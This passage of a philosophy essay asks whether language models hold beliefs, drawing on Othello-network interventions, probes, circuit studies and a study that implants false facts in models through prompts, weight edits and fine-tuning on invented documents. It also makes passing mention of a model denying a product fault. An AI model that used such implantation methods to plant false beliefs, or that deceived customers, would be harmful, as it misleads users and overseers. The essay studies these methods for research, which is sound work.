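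Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and the predictions fitted these even better, with 0.06 errors on average. The interventions therefore did more than reproduce the effect of a different list of moves, and the later layers must respond to the position itself.

But a supposition could have the same effect. A chess student whose teacher says "Suppose that knight were a bishop" will list moves that fit the imagined board. When it is her turn to play, she will go back to the real board, which shows that she was only supposing. The Othello network only predicts moves, so it has no other behavior that could reveal whether its state is a belief or a supposition.

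The altered state may still be false by the standard set in training. Training kept the network's board representations because they matched the position, so one that doesn't match it has failed, even if researchers caused the failure. Similarly, a heart stopped by an electric shock has still failed to pump blood. The experiment is therefore a good example of misrepresentation but a weak example of belief.

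In one example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first alteration changed the disc back to its original colour, and the alteration lasted only when they repeated it in later layers. This looks more like belief, because the network still had the moves in its input and was perhaps using them to correct a mistake. But Nanda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that later layers keep using information still available from earlier ones. They also mention that language models sometimes repair their own computations after an intervention. Such repair could restore any state that had a backup, whether or not it was a belief.

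### Three ways to implant a fact

A language model can use a fact in many more ways than the Othello network can use information about a disc. In Hase and colleagues' experiment, editing a small model's weights changed single facts without changing the related answers. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *Believe It or Not* whether other methods do better. They use "belief depth" to mean the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge.

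They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a fine-tuned model from Meta. The facts fell into four groups:

- egregious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law;
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- false events from before the model's training data ended, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
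- false events from after that date, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They compared three methods of implanting the fact. The simplest was prompting, for which another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions to place before the conversation. The researchers used the most effective set.

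The second method, AlphaEdit, changes the weights directly. It treats a layer's weights as a store that links a subject to a fact about it, and replaces one link with another. To teach the model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it links the internal representation of the ideal baking temperature to "450°F". The method suits short facts better than stories. Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single sentences. Sentences with too little context didn't combine into a coherent account, while longer ones blurred the representation of the subject.

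The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on invented documents that treat the fact as true. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents averaging about 500 tokens, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and revised them to agree better with the description. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model being trained wouldn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. They trained that model to predict the text, as in pre-training.

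### Tests of belief depth

The first group of tests measured whether the model used a fact it wasn't directly asked about. After implanting the false baking temperature, researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their operating temperature. A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

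The second group of tests challenged the fact. In one, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the fact. In a third, Claude argued against the fact for four turns. The last group used probes to compare the model's internal representation of the fact with its representation of ordinary truths.

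| Test | Prompting | Direct weight editing | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks and estimates | Good, except for egregious facts in practical tasks | Poor | Good, except for egregious facts in practical tasks |
| Resistance to challenge | Poor | Poor | Good, except for some egregious facts |
| Ordinary truth probe classifies the fact as true | Usually | Less often | Usually, except for egregious facts |
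| Stricter probe detects that the fact is false | Usually | Usually | Usually, except for the most plausible facts |

Training on documents produced the deepest changes, and longer reasoning did almost nothing to undo them. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one example, it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F.

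The ordinary truth probe, trained on 200 general-knowledge statements, usually classified a fact as true even when the model had been given it only in a prompt. Yet a prompted model often abandoned the fact under pressure. This fits the earlier evidence that such probes can detect what is true in the situation a text describes, even if that situation is hypothetical.

For the stricter test, researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. When the model had been trained on documents, the probe failed to detect any of the false events from after its original training data ended, and missed three of the five from before. It detected most of the other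 false facts, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved them. The invented documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe picked up traces of this.

Implausible falsehoods were the least secure. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law influenced its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when researchers asked it to criticise a passage stating the law, it could identify the law as false. The probability the original model assigned to each falsehood accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation in most of the results.

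### What the implanted facts have in common with beliefs

The study's comparison with pretending is its most useful part for distinguishing attitudes. When Slocum and colleagues told an unaltered model to pretend that a false fact was true, it answered direct questions as expected but often dropped the fact when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. They also trained models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend, and these models stopped giving answers that fitted the false facts once the instruction was removed. Models that learned false facts from documents kept to them under scrutiny and without any instruction to pretend, so those facts don't behave like suppositions.

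The false facts that the models learned from invented documents behave like rather stubborn beliefs. Claude's arguments against them were often good, but some of the models replied with supporting details from the documents. A test that rewards this resistance will score a dogmatist higher than someone who changes her mind for good reasons. Such a test helps to distinguish belief from pretence but shows little about how well a state responds to evidence.

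The models also acquired the facts in an odd way. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. This weakened only the egregious facts, although the model could easily recognise the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Replacing the experts and institutions in the documents with unknown ones made no difference. A person who learned from such documents would be very gullible, but that wouldn't show that they lacked beliefs.

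The tests of depth don't show whether the implanted states are answerable to truth, because the results would be the same either way. The training rewarded the model for predicting documents, and the model succeeded by representing cakes as baking at 450°F. If the state's function is to match that text, it performs that function correctly. But if earlier fine-tuning gave the model a general mechanism for registering facts, the new state could inherit truth as its standard from that mechanism.

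Some evidence also suggests that the effects don't always spread. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the attitudes that models expressed on those subjects but not their behaviour in practical tasks or on loosely related questions. Opinions about factory farming may be harder to apply than a baking temperature. Still, anyone who claims that a model believes something after such training should test how it acts.

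### Familiar names and invented answers

Slocum and colleagues changed a model and measured the results, whereas circuit analysis can start from something a model already does, such as inventing an answer it doesn't have. Anthropic's 2025 circuit study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model's default response is "I don't know." When a question contains a familiar name, features for known people and things suppress that response, and the model answers. The researchers suggested that many invented answers arise when these features suppress the default response even though the model lacks the information.

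Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar mechanism in another model and tested it by intervention. Strengthening one direction made the model refuse questions about things it knew, while strengthening another made it invent details about things it didn't know instead of refusing. The directions affected components that normally carry facts about a name to the place where the model produces its answer. Although the directions came from the pre-trained model, they controlled refusals in the fine-tuned one, which suggests that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism.

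Researchers call it a misfire when the features suppress "I don't know" and the model outputs a made-up answer. Whether the features have misfired depends on what they are supposed to detect. For example, a user might ask where a certain chemist was born, and her name might activate these features, so that the model outputs "Vienna".

| What the model has stored | Where she was born | Is the name familiar? | Does the model have an answer? | Is the output true? |
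|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her name and field, but no birthplace | Graz | Yes | No | No |
| Her name and field, but no birthplace | Vienna | Yes | No | Yes |
| A false report that she was born in Vienna | Graz | Yes | Yes | No |

If the features' function is to register familiar names, they worked properly in all three cases, but if it is to register that the model has an answer, they failed in the first two. Developers who want a model to answer only when it has the information would object to both of those answers, even though the second is true by luck. They would also object to the false birthplace in the third case, but that error comes from what the model stored, not from the features that allowed it to answer.

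The features may have had different functions at different stages of training. During pre-training, recognising a name could help a model predict text by triggering recall of stored details, so the features may have needed to track only familiarity. If fine-tuning then rewarded refusals when the model had no answer, the same features could have acquired the function of indicating whether it had one. But if the tests rewarded guessing, as Kalai and colleagues say most do, training may have favoured suppressing "I don't know" for half-familiar names.

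On the most promising interpretation, then, these features can be wrong about what information the model has stored. A state that represented the model as having an answer would be false whenever the model had none, which would make it a candidate for something like a belief the model has about itself. But this wouldn't show that the stored birthplace was answerable to where the chemist was born.

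### States available for report

The Othello board and the familiar-name features both serve narrow functions. Ordinary beliefs can contribute to almost anything a person says or does, so a state that a model can use in many activities would be a better candidate for a belief. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) looked for such states.

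Their name comes from a theory of the human brain in which most processing is automatic, but a small part enters a "global workspace", where it becomes available for speech, planning and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the examples of an image that pops into someone's head and a plan about where to go shopping.

MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains the method. A tool called the Jacobian lens estimates which concepts an activation is ready to put into words, by measuring its average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. If h is an activation and y is a later output, both lists of numbers, the table's entries are

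∂yᵢ/∂hⱼ

Each entry measures how much a tiny change to one number in the activation changes one number in the output. Averaging over contexts matters because an activation might promote the word "Vienna" in one sentence by accident. The lens picks out a set of representations that Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on the work, places the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers.

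States that a model can use for many purposes come closer to what functional accounts require of belief. If a model could use its representation of a chemist's birthplace to answer a question, plan a trip and calculate a distance, it would be much harder to treat that representation as an input to a single task. But a person can also report a supposition and reason with it without believing it, so being available for these purposes doesn't make a state a belief. For example, a model playing a flat-earther may have "flat" ready to say because the character is about to say it.

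Beliefs also don't all have to be ready for report. The customer-service model that denied a fault in its heaters might never mention the fault, yet rely on a representation of it when advising customers what to repair. Finding a concept in a model also doesn't show which proposition the model represents. If a model is ready to output "Sydney", it might represent Sydney as the capital of Australia, as a wrong answer to avoid, or as a city with an opera house.

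### Rival circuits and artificial states

Even in the Othello network, the internal representation of the board doesn't fully explain how the network predicts legal moves. If the network always worked out the moves from the board, it should compute the board first. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layers at which the board and the moves were completely right. From about the thirtieth move, halfway through the game, the network often got the moves right in an earlier layer than the board. As the board fills up after that, each remaining empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule might work, perhaps one that checks only which discs surround an empty square.

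Yet altering the board changed the network's moves late in the game, with 0.112 errors on average, compared with 1.988 without the alteration. The network may have two circuits for the same task, or it may make a rough prediction first and then refine it using the board. An intervention on the board alone would have suggested that the board explained all the moves. Similarly, a language model might rely on a supposed belief in some answers and reach the same answers by another route in others.

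A poor choice of labels can also mislead researchers. Linear probes for black and white seemed to show that the model had no simple representation of the board, until researchers tried "mine" and "yours" instead. "True" and "false" might be similarly poor labels for the distinctions a language model draws, and an intervention along a direction labelled "true" could change several of those distinctions at once.

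Interventions can also put a model in states it never enters by itself. The unreachable boards are a mild case, and the network's success on them is impressive because its training could not have included those positions. But suppose researchers push an activation ten times further than any ordinary text would, and the model starts to output that the earth is flat. The push may have activated parts of the network unrelated to how it normally represents the earth.

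A safer method is to copy in an activation from a real example. For the Othello network, researchers could take the activation from another game in which the disc is white. The copied activation would occur naturally, although its combination with the other activations from the first game might not.

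## What a functional criterion for belief must satisfy

An intervention can show that a model uses some state, but whether the state is a belief depends on what belief requires. Philosophers have proposed explicit conditions for representation in general and for belief in particular, along with ways to test whether a neural network meets them.

### Harding's tests for representation

Suppose that developers train BERT, an older language model from Google, to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Perhaps the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses this example to ask what would make such an explanation true. She proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property, such as being a noun:

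- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Her test for information is a successful probe. If Z is the property and h the activation, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the activation must carry at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about the property. For example, if half the words are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

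To test whether a model uses information in an activation, researchers remove the information and see whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read an activation, so Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe for the property less certain. The change must also leave the answers of probes for other properties almost the same, and the output must get worse in a way that fits the property. In an example she quotes, a model continues "the man with the children" and gives 99 per cent of the probability to "is" and 1 per cent to "are". Without the information about number, it should give about half to each. If it gave 99 per cent to "was" and 1 per cent to "were", the output might be worse, but the model would still be distinguishing singular from plural.

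To test for misrepresentation, researchers instead push the activation towards the right answer. If the output improves accordingly, the original activation was wrong. For "waltzes", they would push the activation towards "noun" and check whether the model became more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

The result of the test depends on which task the researchers choose. Suppose a state registers the Great Wall as visible from the Moon. If the task is to answer questions truthfully, changing the state to "invisible" improves the output, so the state misrepresented the Wall. But if the task is to predict text in which four writers out of five say "visible", the same change makes the output worse, so by this test the state did not misrepresent the Wall. Harding deliberately stipulates the task because she wants to explain how a model performs whichever task is under study, and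 to avoid the dispute over whether a model has a task independently of human interpretation. That is reasonable for her purposes, but someone who wants to know whether the state is answerable to truth needs a reason to choose one task over the other.

### Yetman's case for leaving out misrepresentation

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions for a state to represent some feature, and none of them mentions error. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable behaviour that relates to the feature and is robust to small changes in circumstances. And the state must play a causal role in producing that behaviour. Yetman claims these conditions are jointly sufficient but leaves open whether they are all necessary.

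Harding included misrepresentation because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that accuracy and error don't explain success and failure on their own. Someone who has a good map of Toronto but always lines up its compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver who never leaves the highways will do fine with a map that is correct only about the highways. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false, so the possibility of error can't be a condition on all representation.

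This is a fair objection to using misrepresentation as a test of whether something is a representation. But the highway example assumes that the map is wrong about the side streets, even though the driver never needs them. The map is like a false belief about the kings of Assyria. If such a belief is a failure, that can't be because of its effect on performance. Harding's test would also miss the error, since correcting the side streets on the map wouldn't improve anyone's driving on the highway.

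The point about knowledge matters less here because a criterion for belief must allow for error, even if a criterion for representation need not.

Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help explain how someone gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Considering more journeys would expose the map's errors in the side streets, though someone would still have to decide which journeys to include.

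### Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the model's output. Their four criteria for such a state are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right on questions where researchers expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model succeeds at its tasks. Researchers can test this only on settled questions, which excludes free will, string theory and whether most people benefit from multivitamins. Because of this limit, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) could not test for accuracy in its experiments and relied on coherence and consistency instead.

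Coherence requires the state to be consistent across related sentences, including combinations such as two claims joined by "and". If it represents the cup as being to the right of the dog, it should also represent the dog as being to the left of the cup. Standard theories of rational belief require coherence, and a measurement that changed with the wording would be unreliable. Without some coherence, it would also be unclear what the model believed. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

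Real models meet this criterion only roughly. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities it measured were rarely exactly coherent but generally needed only modest adjustments to become so. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), larger models passed consistency checks on their answers more often than smaller ones.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work on every subject. This requirement is mainly practical, because a method that works for cities and numbers could then reveal what a model believes about a question nobody has answered. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth.

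The use criterion requires the model to rely on the state in a role appropriate for belief, since beliefs guide action. This is hard to test because how a belief affects action depends on the system's goals. Acquiring additional true beliefs would help an honest model tell the truth and a deceptive one deceive, so the same change in belief could produce opposite outputs.

Researchers can also check whether a model uses a belief in its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares models' stated beliefs with their actions, collecting the two in separate conversations so that a stated belief can't influence the action. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested models on kidney disease screening, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. A single underlying state was enough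 to reconstruct the most capable models' behaviour across 16 prompts that asked for different outputs or decisions, with AUC scores above 0.90 (chance is 0.5).

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tests all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activations along the directions found by probes reliably changed their behaviour. Their coherence was only moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing attitudes such as belief to language models on some philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism.

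### Why the accuracy criterion is not a correctness norm

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy to reasonableness as a requirement for belief, although they acknowledge that reasonableness might seem fairer, since developers control what a model reads and could trick it into having terrible beliefs. They argue that researchers can check accuracy more easily, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the better text on the internet. They add that a reasonable but false belief doesn't explain success in the way that a true one does. They make an exception for models trained on specially selected or invented text, where reasonableness might be the better test.

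The criterion mentions truth but isn't a norm of truth. A state that gives the right answer to 95 of 100 settled questions meets the criterion, whether or not the other five answers were failures. They could be mistakes, or the state could be tracking something that usually goes with truth, such as what most textbooks contain. On subjects outside the test, such as monetary policy, the state could be wrong about everything and still meet the criterion.

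Herrmann and Levinstein also justify the criterion partly by what is useful to interpreters. If a model represented truth badly and this made no difference to its performance, they think it wouldn't be worthwhile for interpreters to call the representations beliefs. That is sensible advice about when to use the word, but a person's false belief about ancient Assyria is still a mistake even if it wouldn't help anyone predict what she does.

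Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies the four criteria for belief to emotions. The use criterion carries over, because a state that represents fear can affect a model's behaviour, but accuracy has no direct counterpart. The closest is whether the fear suits the situation, which Zare calls a normative rather than a factual matter. Accuracy is factual in the sense that one can measure it by counting how many beliefs are true. Under a correctness norm, each false belief would also be defective.

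Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes, because anything that represents truth could mark a false sentence as true. This is right if the model's internal state represents truth. But if the state represents what most people say, it isn't misrepresenting anything when it marks a popular falsehood as true. If switching the mark from "true" to "false" changes the output, that shows the model uses the mark, but not which setting was wrong.

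### Eight demands

None of these proposals was meant to show that a state is answerable to truth. A functional criterion for belief that also did this would have to meet eight demands:

1. The state's content is narrow enough for the state to be wrong.
2. What counts as an error doesn't depend on an observer's purposes.
3. The criterion separates belief from other attitudes, such as supposition and pretence.
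4. The state makes a difference to what the system does.
5. The state responds to evidence.
6. The criterion leaves room for systematically false beliefs.
7. It gives the same verdict on humans and animals as on machines in like cases.
8. Researchers can test whether a system meets it.

The demand for narrow content comes from the disjunction problem. Harding's tests don't remove it, because researchers choose the possible labels in advance. A probe with only the labels "noun" and "verb" will never return "verb, or noun that looks like one". A criterion therefore needs a principled way to decide between rival contents, such as choosing the one that explains the state's successes.

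Researchers could also exclude a rival content by assuming that the system has a particular task. For example, if a brain area responds both to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces, they could assume that its task is to recognise other people, which would make its response to a socket an error. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher supplies this assumption, and that different descriptions of the task give different results. But whether a belief is wrong can't depend on the researcher's choice, because someone who mistakes a scarecrow for a farmer is wrong whatever a psychologist studying her is interested in. The task should instead come from the system's own history, and Shea points to natural selection and learning as processes that can supply it.

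The purposes of a system's makers are no better a basis for the criterion than those of an observer. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models represent a class of appropriate text, which their makers construct, rather than representing the world directly. On this view, a false sentence could be a good example of the text the makers wanted.

The four criteria also don't distinguish belief from every other kind of state. If the current speaker is usually a well-informed assistant, a state that represents what the speaker thinks will be accurate on plain questions. It could also be fairly coherent, work on every subject and help determine what the assistant says next. Herrmann and Levinstein require a role "appropriate for belief", but they don't say how this role differs from that of supposition or of representing someone else's view. Researchers would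 need tests like the flat-earther's speech to tell these states apart.

Causal use must involve more than looking up a stored answer. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't help with 13 × 12. Yetman describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick tested whether a language model was only looking up the names of colours. They gave it 60 numerical colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time. They then shifted all the pairings systematically, so that every code had a new name but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model did about as well, at 36 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when the pairings were random. It can hardly have memorised the shifted pairs, so it was probably using the relations between the colours.

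Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time. In the standard Bayesian account, someone with credences P₀ who learns E, and nothing stronger, should adopt the new credences

P₁(p) = P₀(p | E)

Suppose a model's credence that a museum closes on Mondays is 0.8. It then reads a recent visitor's report of going there on a Monday, which it would expect to find with probability 0.1 if the museum closes on Mondays and 0.7 if it doesn't. Its new credence should be 0.08/(0.08 + 0.14), or about 0.36. If the user only begs the model to agree that the museum is open on Mondays, its credence should stay close to 0.8. Few people update this exactly, so a criterion should require only that the state tends to move in the right direction when evidence arrives, and doesn't move nearly as readily without it. High confidence is not enough to show that a state meets this criterion.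 *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* distinguishes the strength of a belief from its stability within a wider system of beliefs, and a state could have either without the other.

A criterion for belief must allow for systematically false beliefs, which limits how much it can rely on accuracy. Suppose two models are trained in the same way, one on ordinary text and the other on text that swaps every country's capital with its second-largest city. The second model will get nearly every capital wrong. If its states are otherwise just like those of the first, it would be odd to say that only the first model has beliefs about capitals. Herrmann and Levinstein can handle this case by testing accuracy on other subjects. That wouldn't work if the developers had invented all the training text, which is presumably why Herrmann and Levinstein suggest reasonableness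 as the standard for such models. Accuracy is better treated as evidence that researchers have found the right state than as part of what makes the state a belief.

Comparing a model with people and animals shows that some conditions on belief are too strict. Someone with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes, yet she still believes there is a cup in front of her while she is looking at it. So a model's failure to retain anything between conversations doesn't by itself show that it has no beliefs. Nobody knows whether human brains store beliefs about cities and beliefs about numbers in the same format, and we would still attribute beliefs to people if the formats turned out to differ. Uniformity is therefore a poor condition on belief, though it is reasonable to want from a measuring technique. Requiring rich logical combinations would also count against a rabbit that smells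 a fox, since the rabbit can't tell us whether it accepts two claims joined by "and".

The requirement that error not depend on observers is the hardest to combine with testability, because a state's function depends on its history. But developers often have records of how they trained a model, whereas biologists have no such records for rabbits. Researchers could therefore run Harding's correction test using the training score to measure success, instead of a task they chose themselves. They would focus on cases where the truth differs from what writers or raters think. If correcting a false state usually raised the training score in these cases, truth would better explain why training kept states of that kind. If it usually lowered the score, agreement with people would be the better explanation. Correction lowers the score in the Great Wall case, but raises it for a factoring problem that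 everyone has got wrong and whose answer a program checks. The test would be less informative about a state that never affected the score.

### Six systems compared

The table compares six systems on the first five demands, because those apply to the states of a particular system. E marks a cell that rests mainly on evidence, including everyday knowledge of how the system works, and T marks one that rests mainly on a theory of content or function.

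| System | Content narrow enough for error? | Error independent of observers? | Distinct from other attitudes? | Causal use? | Response to evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall thermometer | Yes, the temperature (T) | No, its makers and users set the standard (T) | No (E) | No, only people use the reading (E) | Only to heat (E) |
| Encyclopedia | Yes, through the meanings of its words (T) | No, its editors set the standard (T) | No (E) | No, only people use the entries (E) | No, unless an editor revises it (E) |
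| Pre-trained model | Unsettled between the facts and what people write (T) | Yes, but the standard is usually agreement with text (T) | Not shown (E) | Partial (E) | Not shown (E) |
| Othello network | Yes, what is on each square (T) | Yes, from training (T) | Impossible to tell, since it does only one thing (E) | Yes (E) | Yes, but only to moves (E) |
| Fine-tuned assistant | Unsettled on most subjects (T) | Plausible where a program checks the answers (T) | Doubtful, since the state can change with the role (E) | Yes, across many decisions (E) | Mixed, since pressure also works (E) |
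| Model with an implanted falsehood | Probably, the false claim (T) | Yes, but the standard may be agreement with the invented text (T) | Yes, from pretence (E) | Yes, if the claim is plausible (E) | Weak (E) |

The thermometer and the encyclopedia are the easy cases, but they fail for somewhat different reasons. If the thermometer were connected to a boiler as a thermostat, its state would affect what the system does, but it still couldn't take account of evidence that someone had left a lamp next to it. The encyclopedia fails because it does nothing with its entries.

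The entry for causal use in a pre-trained model relies on Hase and colleagues, whose edits to a small model rarely affected its answers to related questions. New information in the preceding text also changes a pre-trained model's output, but in much the same way whether the text reports evidence or tells a story.

The Othello network provides the clearest case for error but the least evidence that its states are beliefs. The fine-tuned assistant is almost the reverse, since it uses information in many kinds of decision, but it is unclear whether its states have to match the world. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments raise the doubt about whether those states are beliefs or role-play.

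The model with the implanted falsehood tests whether a criterion allows false beliefs. A single implanted fact about baking leaves the model right about nearly everything else, so it can still meet the accuracy criterion. The weak entry for response to evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues' tests, but a weak response alone can't rule out belief, since people can be stubborn too. The criterion should depend on whether states of that kind usually respond to evidence, and testing one implanted fact at a time doesn't show this.

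The entries in the content and error columns depend on theory in every row. More of the usual experiments would fill in the other three columns without changing these two. Two researchers could therefore agree about every probe and intervention on the assistant and still disagree about whether any of its states is ever mistaken. If one thinks that functions come from training and the other thinks they come only from people's purposes, no further intervention on the finished model will resolve their disagreement. The first researcher could at least learn what the functions are by comparing how different kinds of training change a model.

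### Whether a normativist could accept the criterion

A normativist is unlikely to accept these demands as a definition of belief. A state that meets them may fail in its function when it is false, but if the norm of truth is an "ought", failing in a function isn't the same as violating that norm. She could still treat meeting the demands as a sign of belief, just as doctors recognised diabetes by sugar in the urine long before anyone knew about insulin, without having to think the sugar was the disease.

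How easily she can do so depends on her view. If she is a conceptual normativist, she can use the criterion to decide when to apply the concept of belief without taking it to define that concept. Wedgwood could treat a tendency to respond to evidence as a sign of rationality, even if nobody can define rationality without normative terms. Similarly, we can recognise a good chess player by her results without being able to define good play. The eight demands don't include the intention that Steglich-Petersen requires in the primary cases, but on his view states that met them might still count as beliefs by extension.

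A sign can fail in unfamiliar cases. Sugar in the urine is a sign of diabetes, but some people without diabetes have it because of an unusual kidney condition. The only uncontroversial believers are humans and perhaps some animals, so nobody has been able to check whether the criterion also works for machines. Suppose the norm applies only to a creature that can recognise that it ought to give up a false belief. Adult humans meet this condition, but a model might satisfy all eight demands without meeting it. The normativist could then say that the model meets the criterion but has no beliefs. To be consistent, she would have to say the same about the rabbit, and many normativists want to allow that animals have beliefs.

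If she weakens the norm so that it applies to the rabbit, it also seems to apply to a model that meets the same functional demands. If it does, the same states satisfy her definition and the functional criterion, and she and the functionalist disagree only about why those states are beliefs.
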